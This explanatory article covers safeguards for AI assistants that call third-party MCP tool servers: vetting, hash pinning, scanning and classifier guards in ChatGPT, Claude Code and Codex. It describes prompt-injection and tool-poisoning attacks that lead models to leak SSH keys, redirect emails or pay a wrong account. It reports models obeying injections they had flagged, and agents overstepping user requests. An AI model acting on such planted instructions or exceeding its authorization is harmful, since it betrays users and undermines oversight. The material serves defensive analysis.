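# Safeguards for AI assistants that call untrusted tool servers: screening, domain blocking and user confirmation

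## How an assistant uses a third-party tool server, and what can go wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can act outside the conversation by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message or move money. Many of these tools run on third-party servers that the assistant's maker may never have examined. A request to such a server can carry private data or set off a payment, and the reply can contain instructions the user never gave. To reduce these risks, makers of assistants vet servers, screen calls and results automatically, block dangerous web addresses, and ask the user before a tool changes anything. ChatGPT is the best-documented case because OpenAI has described its safeguards in some detail.

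### Host, model and server

The common standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an application list and call tools on a separate server. In MCP, the application the user works in, such as ChatGPT, is called the *host*. The host runs the model, keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent, and opens a separate connection to each server. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools over that connection, either from the user's own machine or across the internet. The designers meant each server to receive only the information it needs, and not to see the whole conversation or the other servers.

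The model never contacts a server itself. It writes a request, which the host may or may not forward. Any check on an outgoing call has to happen after the model writes the request and before the host forwards it.

In a fictional example, the bookkeeper of a small firm has connected ChatGPT to an invoicing server that OpenAI has not reviewed. The server offers two tools. `list_invoices` returns the firm's unpaid invoices, and `pay_invoice` takes an invoice number, an amount and a bank account, and sends the money. The free-text field of one invoice contains an instruction to the assistant to pay the sum into an account ending in 9032, but the supplier's real account ends in 4471.

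### One call from start to finish

Before the user types anything, the host sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema (a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool takes). The host puts these definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from, so the context already contains text chosen by the server's operator. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when an attacker hides instructions in these definitions.

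Now the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT to pay whatever is due this week. The model matches the request against the tool descriptions and writes a call to `list_invoices`. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one. The host sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` message containing the tool name and arguments. In the current version of the protocol, the tool name also appears in a header outside the message body, so a company's gateway can authorize or refuse a call without reading the body (Model Context Protocol release notes, 2026).

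The host cannot see what the server does next. The server runs its code and sends back a result, which may be text, images, audio, links or structured data. It may also send a question for the user (elicitation) and wait for the reply before it finishes. The host then passes the result to the model, which puts the planted note in the same context as the bookkeeper's request.

If the model follows the note, its next call looks like this, slightly simplified:

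```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "1042",
      "amount": 1850,
      "account": "ending 9032"
    }
  }
}
```

The call is well formed and fits what the bookkeeper asked for. The tool and invoice are real and the amount is right, but the account is wrong. A check that looks only at this message can't catch the error because it has nothing to compare the account with.

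The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification leaves most of the protection to whoever builds the host. It requires servers to validate their inputs and sanitize their outputs, but a malicious operator will ignore that. The important measures for hosts are recommendations: they "SHOULD" keep a person in the loop who can deny calls, show the user a call's arguments before sending them, and validate results before passing them to the model. "SHOULD" permits exceptions, so two hosts can both comply with MCP and protect their users very differently.

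### Reads, writes and how ChatGPT came to do both

`list_invoices` is a read call, which fetches information without changing anything. `pay_invoice` is a write action, which changes something outside the conversation. Sending, editing and deleting are also write actions. Most of the safeguards focus on writes because a mistaken one can be impossible to undo.

Read calls can also leak data, because their arguments go to the server, and the server's operator can keep them. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* gives the example of a flight-booking server whose read tool, supposedly for fetching a flight schedule, also has input fields for a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and their home address. A model that fills in these fields leaks all of that information through a read call. Hosts also can't be sure that a tool only reads data, because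 they rely on a label (an annotation) that the server itself attaches, and OpenAI warns that a tool labelled read-only can still perform a write.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea for MCP to the summer of 2024 and its public release, by the AI company Anthropic, to 25 November of that year. In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Monthly downloads of its development kits grew from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later, though these figures do not show how many people use it.

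The first version of MCP had no rules for authorization, which is how a server checks that a caller has permission. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) traces how each of the four later revisions added some. Those rules stop a stranger from using the bookkeeper's access, but they don't prevent the call above, because the bookkeeper has authorized ChatGPT to pay invoices.

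Until September 2025, ChatGPT's built-in tools mostly read or fetched data, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025). Developer mode, which arrived that month, let ChatGPT connect to any MCP server and make both read and write calls. Auth0 (2025), an identity-management company, published a setup guide on 11 September. VentureBeat described a launch demonstration in which ChatGPT checked a balance at the payments company Stripe and created a customer invoice there, with a confirmation step before the write. A second demonstration used two servers in sequence, with ChatGPT issuing a refund through Stripe and then sending a Slack message to tell the customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* noted that every write needed its own confirmation. OpenAI called the feature "powerful but dangerous", and its developer guide,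 *ChatGPT Developer mode*, still uses that phrase.

Connecting a server to ChatGPT has become easier. According to OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI has revised more recently than its other material, a user with the right permissions no longer has to turn on developer mode. They enter the server's address, read a risk warning and tick a box marked "I understand and want to continue". OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about who gets write access. According to the developer guide, developer mode, with reads and writes, is available to individual Plus and Pro subscribers as well as to organizations. The help page reserves full MCP support for business, enterprise and education customers and limits Pro users to reading.

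The current specification, the revision of 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything a server needs to handle it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

### Four sources of harm

The operator of the invoicing server may be malicious. They can poison the tool descriptions, ask for more data than a tool needs and keep it, or mark a write as a read so that the host lets it through. Their `pay_invoice` tool could also accept a correct call, with the account ending in 4471, then send the money to a different account and return a false confirmation. Inspecting the call would not catch this, because the harm happens after the call has left the host. The only real protection against this kind of server is to recognize it beforehand and not connect it.

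**A server with an honest operator returns planted text.** Someone else has put instructions into data that the server stores, and the server returns them with the rest of the data. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in content the model reads and meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The note on the invoice is one example. OpenAI gives another, a customer-support server that an attacker can use to deliver an injection just by filing a support request. OpenAI says of the usual remedy, "Trusting a MCP's developer does not make this safe."

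An injection can also work across servers. MCP keeps the connections to servers separate, as its designers intended, but every result goes into the single context from which the model writes all its calls. OpenAI describes attacks that arrive through one server, such as email, and prompt the model to fetch sensitive data from an internal tool and write it to a customer-support system whose records the attacker can see. This can happen even if both of the other servers are trustworthy. Dhamsania makes the same point about a compromised server, and cites a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which attacks on an agent with five connected servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. Dhamsania does not describe the attacks or the model, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often they would work on ChatGPT.

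**The model can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker.** It might confuse invoice 1042 with 1024, pay one twice, or take "whatever is due" to include a disputed invoice. A filter that looks for malicious text won't catch these mistakes. OpenAI warns developers that an incorrect write can accidentally destroy, alter or share data, and asks them to read the input of each write carefully before they approve it, a safeguard that depends heavily on the reader.

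A user may want to cause harm. For example, a bookkeeper who is stealing from the firm could ask ChatGPT to pay invoices into a private account. An honest user may also be deceived, perhaps by a forged email from a "supplier" announcing new bank details, and then type in the wrong account number themselves. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026), written for organizations that use ChatGPT, lists misleading widgets as a risk. Widgets are small interfaces that a third-party developer can display inside a chat, and a misleading one could push a user into something unsafe. The whitepaper also lists prompt injection, model errors and malicious servers, but not users with bad intentions. Such a user is a problem for any design that relies on confirmation, because the person asked to confirm the payment is the one who wants it to go through.

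### The safeguards OpenAI lists

OpenAI does not vet or certify the custom servers that its customers connect, but in its whitepaper it lists protections that apply even to unvetted servers. It describes them in two sentences, one of them on confirmation, and does not say where each protection operates. The placement below is inferred from the rest of the whitepaper and from OpenAI's other pages.

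| Safeguard, in OpenAI's terms | Likely place on the path of a call |
|---|---|
| Policy screening of MCP prompts | Before the model acts on text from the server or the user |
| Blocking of known malicious domains | When a user connects a server, or when a call or link would reach a listed address |
| Checks on write-capable actions | After the model requests a write, before the host sends it |
| Online moderation of tool calls | During the call, on the outgoing request and on what comes back |
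| Offline moderation of tool calls | Afterwards, on records of the call |
| User confirmation | Before the host sends a write |

The top row is the vaguest. OpenAI may use "prompts" to mean what users type, the technical MCP sense of ready-made prompts that servers can offer alongside their tools, or any text a server supplies. Elsewhere in the whitepaper, OpenAI mentions "import-time scanning", which suggests that at least some screening happens when a server first connects. Developers have run into similar screening. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *MCP connector rejected with {“detail”:”Connector is not safe”}*, a reply on behalf of the engineering team blamed the rejection of harmless servers on a false positive from "our safety scanner".

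Similar evidence suggests that one online moderation check runs before ChatGPT sends a call to the server. *Intermittent ChatGPT MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer's post, reports that when ChatGPT refused a call, the server had received no request and logged nothing. OpenAI also lists monitoring for prompt injection and malicious content from the server, which has to examine what the server sends back. Offline moderation happens too late to protect the payment on invoice 1042, but it could still expose a bad server, which OpenAI can then disable for everyone.

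Confirmation is the layer that the bookkeeper would see, and OpenAI's descriptions of it do not agree. According to the whitepaper, write actions are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation", but a later page describes looser settings that administrators can choose, including one that asks only before important or sensitive actions. On its newer help page, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask" for confirmation, depending on the app's permissions, the context and the possible impact, and that it may block some especially risky actions without offering them for approval. The newer wording is the safer guide to what users will see today.

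Even with all these safeguards, OpenAI tells organizations not to connect a custom server "unless they know and fully trust the underlying application". That advice addresses malicious server operators. To guard against planted text, OpenAI also advises against using any server that could contain malicious or untrusted input, even if its developer is trustworthy. Taken literally, this rules out an invoicing server, which holds text written by every supplier that sends a bill, and most servers that handle email, support tickets or shared documents.

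## Vetting a server and freezing its tool list

The first chance to stop a bad server is when someone connects it. The host then has the server's address and tool definitions, and the user may know something about the operator, but nobody has yet seen how the server handles a call.

### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term tool poisoning and demonstrated the attack on Cursor, an AI programming assistant. The company built a working addition tool named `add`. Its description included instructions to read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, and pass the contents in an extra argument called `sidenote`. It also instructed the model to explain the mathematics of addition without mentioning the file. Cursor's model complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog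 did not show the full arguments, so the user could approve the call without seeing the key.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server offering another `add` tool. The tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to one address for technical reasons. The model then used the trusted server to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. In the same way, a poisoned calculator could redirect payments that the bookkeeper makes through an honest invoicing server.

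How often this works depends mostly on the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026. They repeated the attacks across 12 setups, made up of eleven agent frameworks (software kits for building assistants) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only ten times, but in four of those cases it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

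In about half of the runs counted as successful, the model called a dummy tool that recorded its input and passed nothing on. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that a planted secret reached their test server in 12.1% of the successful runs. The best models may also have been trained on similar attacks, since the scenarios come from published techniques, so a new attack could work better against them.

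### When a server changes after approval

Invariant Labs also described the *rug pull*, in which a server offers harmless definitions until the user approves them and then replaces them with poisoned ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term more broadly. Its examples include new code behind an unchanged tool, a compromised dependency (a software component the server relies on), and an address redirected to an attacker's machine.

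In the best-known real case, the malicious code arrived in an update. The package `postmark-mcp`, hosted on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, let an assistant send email through the Postmark service. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised. The security company Koi found that the next, version 1.0.16, contained one extra line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain linked to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of malicious packages, gives the same version number and method.

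Postmark had nothing to do with the package and describes its author as an impersonator who built up trust before adding the backdoor, so it is a stretch to call this a trusted server gone bad. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was clean for two days, whereas Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate "for months".

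The damage is also uncertain. Koi, which sells a product for screening packages, suggested that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking. It based this figure on 1,500 weekly downloads, a guess that a fifth of those were in active use, and another guess about how much email each organization sent. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

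According to Koi, the update changed only that one line of code. Someone who compared the tool definitions before and after the update would have found no difference.

### ChatGPT's procedure for connecting a server

The fullest version of ChatGPT's procedure applies to organizations. On its help page, OpenAI describes it roughly as follows:

1. An authorized member enters the server's address, sets up authentication and acknowledges the risk warning.
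2. ChatGPT fetches the tool list, and the member reviews the tools and their metadata. In the older interface, the member starts this step with a button marked "Scan Tools".
3. The member tries out the tools in a private draft, including any that write.
4. An administrator or owner reviews the safety warnings, which pay particular attention to write actions, and publishes the connection to the workspace. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator can also switch off individual actions and choose which groups get access.
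5. ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools and their inputs. Changes that the server's developer makes later do not take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them.
6. To update the snapshot, the administrator presses "Refresh". On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions start switched off and ChatGPT shows changes to existing actions as a diff, a comparison of the old and new versions.

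Customers make most of the vetting decisions, because OpenAI reviews only the apps in its own approved registry. The snapshot of the tool list takes effect when an administrator approves a connection for a workspace, and the help page describes no equivalent for individual subscribers.

If the operator of the invoicing server renames the `account` argument of `pay_invoice` to `iban`, the live tool no longer matches the snapshot. The bookkeeper's payments can then start to fail, and will keep failing until an administrator refreshes the tool list. If the operator instead adds an optional argument, such as a payment reference, calls may still work. OpenAI says that the error message does not prompt the user to request an update, and that ChatGPT does not notify administrators when an app needs review.

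This is awkward for security as well as convenience. If the operator poisons a description but leaves the arguments alone, the snapshot should keep the new text away from the model. But the calls would probably still work, so nobody would have a reason to inspect the server and discover the attempt. The administrator may see the poisoned text only at the next refresh, perhaps while hurrying to fix a broken payment tool. One bad sentence is harder to spot in a long diff when colleagues are waiting.

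Reading the diff may not be enough either, because some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this mismatch an "approval-view fidelity gap". Shaikh and Montaruli tried encoded-text attacks in 209 runs and none worked, so the danger may be modest for now.

### What automatic scanning catches

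OpenAI does not explain in its whitepaper what its import-time scanning looks for or how often it makes mistakes, but tests of other scanners give an idea of how hard such scanning is.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged tool descriptions containing instruction-like phrases, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The check for instruction-like phrases accounted for every detection. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that pointed the model to a related tool, which is normal and useful. The attacks that got through included instructions in another language, instructions phrased as policy, and instructions that arrived in a tool's results, where a scan of descriptions could not have found them.

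A scanner from Cisco did worse in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers, at a false-positive rate of 16.3%, so its alerts didn't help distinguish tampered servers from clean ones. The test used the scanner's fixed text patterns without its language-model analyzer, so it provides little evidence about scanners that use a model to read the descriptions, as OpenAI's may do. The patterns missed reworded injections and servers whose code had changed while their definitions stayed the same. A model might catch the rewordings, but it would still miss the code changes if it read only the definitions.

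Because poisoned tools are rare, most of a scanner's alarms will be false. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no overt tool poisoning. The statistical upper limit was about 3 servers in 10,000, although the scan would have missed disguised instructions. If 10,000 servers had one tool each and three were poisoned, Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would catch one or two of the three and raise about 720 false alarms, at the rates they measured. Administrators who get that many false alarms will soon stop reading them.

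### Pinning a hash of each definition

A host can detect a changed tool definition without interpreting it. When someone approves a tool, the host computes and stores a *hash* of the definition, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one character of the text does. The host computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list. If the new hash differs from the stored one, the host can refuse the tool or ask for a fresh approval. Invariant Labs recommended this kind of pinning in 2025.

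Shaikh and Montaruli propose hashing each tool's description and input schema. That would miss a change to the tool's annotations, so an operator could relabel a write as a read without setting off the check. Hashing the whole definition would catch that change. A frozen snapshot like ChatGPT's preserves the approved text for the model to work from, which a hash alone can't do.

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared a server's old and new descriptions or otherwise checked the text. Nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, as one would expect if the framework made no difference. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, and some attacks relied on copying the name of a legitimate tool. Its developers had not designed that rule to defend against poisoning.

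When Shaikh and Montaruli reported such weaknesses to four organizations, all four declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of MCP's own development kit replied that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, since an attacker would control any notice of a change. LangChain sees its library's job as passing definitions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, the maker of Haystack, expects users to vet a server like any other outside service. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the check to whoever builds the finished assistant, and none of these frameworks did as much as ChatGPT's snapshot does.

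Pinning can't help if the server was malicious from the start, because the host then stores the hash of a malicious definition and checks on every connection that it hasn't changed. The definition may not look suspicious. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware before the assistant had called any tool. Asking the user to confirm tool calls would therefore not have helped. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) adds that one part of the malware hijacked the clipboard, and that the wallets behind it had taken in about $49,900 since February, according to Apiiro, the security company that found the servers.

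Those servers had to run on the victim's own computer. ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, or to private ones through a tunnel, so a user who connects to somebody else's server doesn't run that kind of malware on their own machine. However, the user can't inspect the remote server's code, and the operator can replace it at any time without publishing a new version.

Freezing the tool list also misses new code behind an unchanged definition. A hash of the tool definitions would still have matched when `postmark-mcp` turned malicious. People who run a server themselves can also pin the version of the whole package, and anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the extra line of code. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers still silently pulled in new dependencies.

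### Public registries offer little help

The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX looked at 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found that the marketplaces listing them had not vetted them. Some entries pointed to expired domains, which a stranger may be able to register and use to run a different server.

Another limitation of the official MCP registry is that it does not store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see whether a tool has changed. Kraishan instead compared what the registry does record, which is each server's description, software packages and web address. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had kept the same identifiers while their description or destination changed. For most of these servers, only the description had changed, but 370 servers, or 4.2% of the total, had moved to a different host under the same name.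 Kraishan believes that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared in the registry. If tool definitions change at anything like that pace, a frozen snapshot will soon be out of date, and administrators will regularly have diffs to read. Popularity is a poor guide to a server's security, since the number of stars a server had on GitHub, the code-sharing site, showed almost no correlation with the number of security problems in its code. Silent changes were a better warning sign. Servers with them had about three times the odds of a serious finding, though Kraishan suspects that careless maintenance causes both.

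### Trying out a server with mock data

Because a tool's definition reveals so little about its code, some researchers test what a server does. In *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the assistant's model writes trial calls with made-up arguments before it sends any real data. A model then compares each result with the tool's description, and the host rejects the server if too many results look malicious or inconsistent. MCPShield also runs the server in a restricted environment that records its file and network activity, and periodically compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

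Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six models. Without it, the assistants withstood an average of 10.05% of the attacks, and with it they withstood 95.30%. MCPShield also rejected some harmless servers, from 2.35% of them with GPT-4o-mini to 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. At the higher rate, a company would probably switch the check off.

The trial calls accounted for much of the detection for most attacks, but they caught only between 2.4% and 55% of rug pulls, depending on the model, because a server that misbehaves later can act normally during the trial. The restricted environment and the later comparisons caught most of the rest. Zhou and colleagues also send each trial call with a flag that marks it as a mock call. If a malicious server can read the flag, it can limit its misbehavior to real calls.

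MCPShield would be harder to use with ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues studied servers that run on the user's own system, where the host can monitor files and network connections. With a remote server, the host receives only the reply. Trial calls would still be possible, but testing `pay_invoice` on a live payment system is risky. A trial call to `postmark-mcp` would have returned an ordinary success message while the server copied the email elsewhere.

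### Signed statements and closed tool lists

A host can also check who vouches for a server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from Enclawed, which makes a security-focused host for AI agents. A server publishes a small signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key is on a list the organization fixed in advance, and that the key is authorized for the claimed sensitivity level. The statement can also name the web hosts it is valid for, which stops an attacker from reusing it on another server.

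Once a server is admitted, Enclawed lets the assistant use only the tools on a closed list for that server and refuses any other tool when it is called. ChatGPT similarly leaves new actions off until an administrator enables them. Metere's main example is Google's Gmail server, whose list contains tools for reading mail and composing drafts. If the server later added a tool that deletes every message, the assistant could not use it. Google publishes no signed statement of this kind, so Enclawed relies on the signature of its own Gmail extension. That signature records Enclawed's decision to allow the connection and contains no promise from Google.

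Metere used a language model to attack the system with 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the host refused them all. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the host requires an exact match for each tool name and the attacking model never had a signing key. The test is best read as a search for programming errors. It was still worth doing, since Metere's adversarial testing had exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which did not tie statements to particular hosts.

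Metere states that the system does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its allowed tools. If `pay_invoice` is on the list and the server's operator sends the money elsewhere, every check will still pass.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same limit for signed code. A signature proves who published the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not what it does. The paper's malicious tool extracts text from scanned documents and has permission to contact a text-recognition service. It keeps a salary sheet from one call and adds it to the next permitted request, which should contain only an invoice. The signature is valid and the destination is allowed. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and destinations a tool can reach, failed to stop the leak in every trial, although it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted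 address.

The result was the same in a wider test, in which Aun and colleagues generated 91 variants of the attack and checked them against a list of permitted destinations. The list stopped all 71 variants that sent data to the attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host.

Aun and colleagues assume that the code may be malicious and limit the data it can access. For each call, the host starts disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to receive. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service never receives the salary sheet and so cannot leak it. In 153 attack runs they detected no leak, while the baseline defences and a weakened version of their own system leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

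An organization would have to label its data and decide what each destination may receive, which is a lot of work for a small firm. The host also has to run the tool itself, so the method can't contain a remote server that belongs to someone else. The method protects only against leaks, so a harmful command to a permitted destination, such as a payment to the account ending in 9032, would still go through.

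## Screening a tool call before it is sent

Once the host has vetted and accepted a server, its next chance to prevent harm comes just before it sends each call the model writes. The host can use a *classifier*, usually a second language model, to judge whether the call looks harmful or goes beyond what the user asked for. It can also apply a *fixed rule*, which compares the tool's name, the caller's identity or an argument with a list or pattern written in advance.

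A classifier needs a lot of context to screen a tool call. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed call, and the tool's schema with some notes on its effects, but not the model's reasoning. It returns Allow or Block, and a block ends the task. An error, a timeout or garbled output also counts as a block. Engineers call this *failing closed*, which means refusing to proceed when a required check can't be carried out.

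A rule can screen a call without reading the conversation. If the assistant may call `list_invoices` but not `pay_invoice`, the host only has to check the tool's name. When the model calls a forbidden tool, the host can return an error for the model to pass on to the user. Or the host can leave the tool out of the list it gives the model, in which case the user finds that the assistant has no way to pay invoices.

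### How often guard models get it wrong

Many guard models are trained to recognize harmful text, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. But a harmful tool call, such as a payment to the wrong account, may contain only ordinary data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, as a judge of tool calls. It flagged 85% of a curated set of policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert an assistant from its task, it flagged only 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless calls.

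Llama Guard 3 did worse in *ToolSafe* (2026), where it caught 22% of the unsafe calls in a set drawn from the AgentDojo benchmark and 15% in a set drawn from ASB. The paper's own model, TS-Guard, which is built to judge single tool calls, caught 89% and 94%. The false-alarm rates given here are calculated from the paper's accuracy, recall and F1 scores. TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe calls in the AgentDojo set, compared with about 4% for Llama Guard 3. In a third set, drawn from the AgentHarm benchmark of harmful user requests, TS-Guard caught 97% of the unsafe calls but also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. Everyday traffic is probably easier to judge than this third set, but a guard's catch rate is clearly of little use without its false-alarm rate.

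How well screening works also depends on the underlying model. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports how reliably each model ranked a harmful call above a harmless one in AgentDojo's banking tasks, which resemble the bookkeeper's work. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.55 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.92. These scores are rough because the set contains only nine attacks.

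*StepGuard* (2026) examines why guards fail, sorting 307 false alarms and 268 misses by cause. Most of the false alarms occurred because the guard gave too much weight to a sensitive-sounding tool name or a suspicious context, and too little to what the user had authorized and what the call would do. A guard could easily make this mistake with a tool named `pay_invoice`. The misses had more varied causes, including sequences of calls that were harmless individually but harmful together.

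A check before execution can also catch some ordinary mistakes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran six models through 580 scenarios, and its guardrail corrected 19.9% of their failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It did 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points better than extra instructions in the prompt. However, more than half of the stronger models' failures were calls they should have made but didn't, so the result is weak evidence of how well a guard blocks harmful calls.

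### Claude Code: a classifier in place of the human prompt

Some companies now let a classifier approve actions on the user's behalf. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier makes most of these approval decisions.

Claude Code allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. These are calls to read-only tools, actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules, and file edits inside the current project, which the user can review through version control. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to third-party tools. Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage rereads the same material and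 reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes the assistant's own prose so that it can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because planted text can enter through them, and a separate detector checks those results. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Without them, however, the classifier can't determine where a tool call's argument came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", for example, the assistant could have looked it up or invented it.

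When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to bypass the block. Claude Code pauses to prompt the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it shuts down instead.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

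Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

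Vague requests make the problem much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

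Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between their figures and Anthropic's. They attribute the gap to the different workload, as they deliberately chose hard cases. But people often give assistants the kind of request they had in mind, such as "pay whatever is due this week". The unreviewed edits matter for other hosts too. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the assistant often got the same result by editing a file, so checking one tool may achieve little if another, unchecked tool can do the same job.

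The classifier has improved since those tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, in a study where most of the human testers approved them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a further set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, so it had not merely learned the known examples.

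In a third test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with every permission check switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop and the test shows little about how well it works. The effect was larger in the results for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, whose automatic reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

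Interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. All the measurements above come from programming, so someone who uses a Claude app to pay bills will rely on the same kind of check with much less evidence about how it performs there. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

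### Codex and Qwen Code made different choices

Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks for approval to act outside it. Since April 2026, a second Codex agent has been able to give that approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times.

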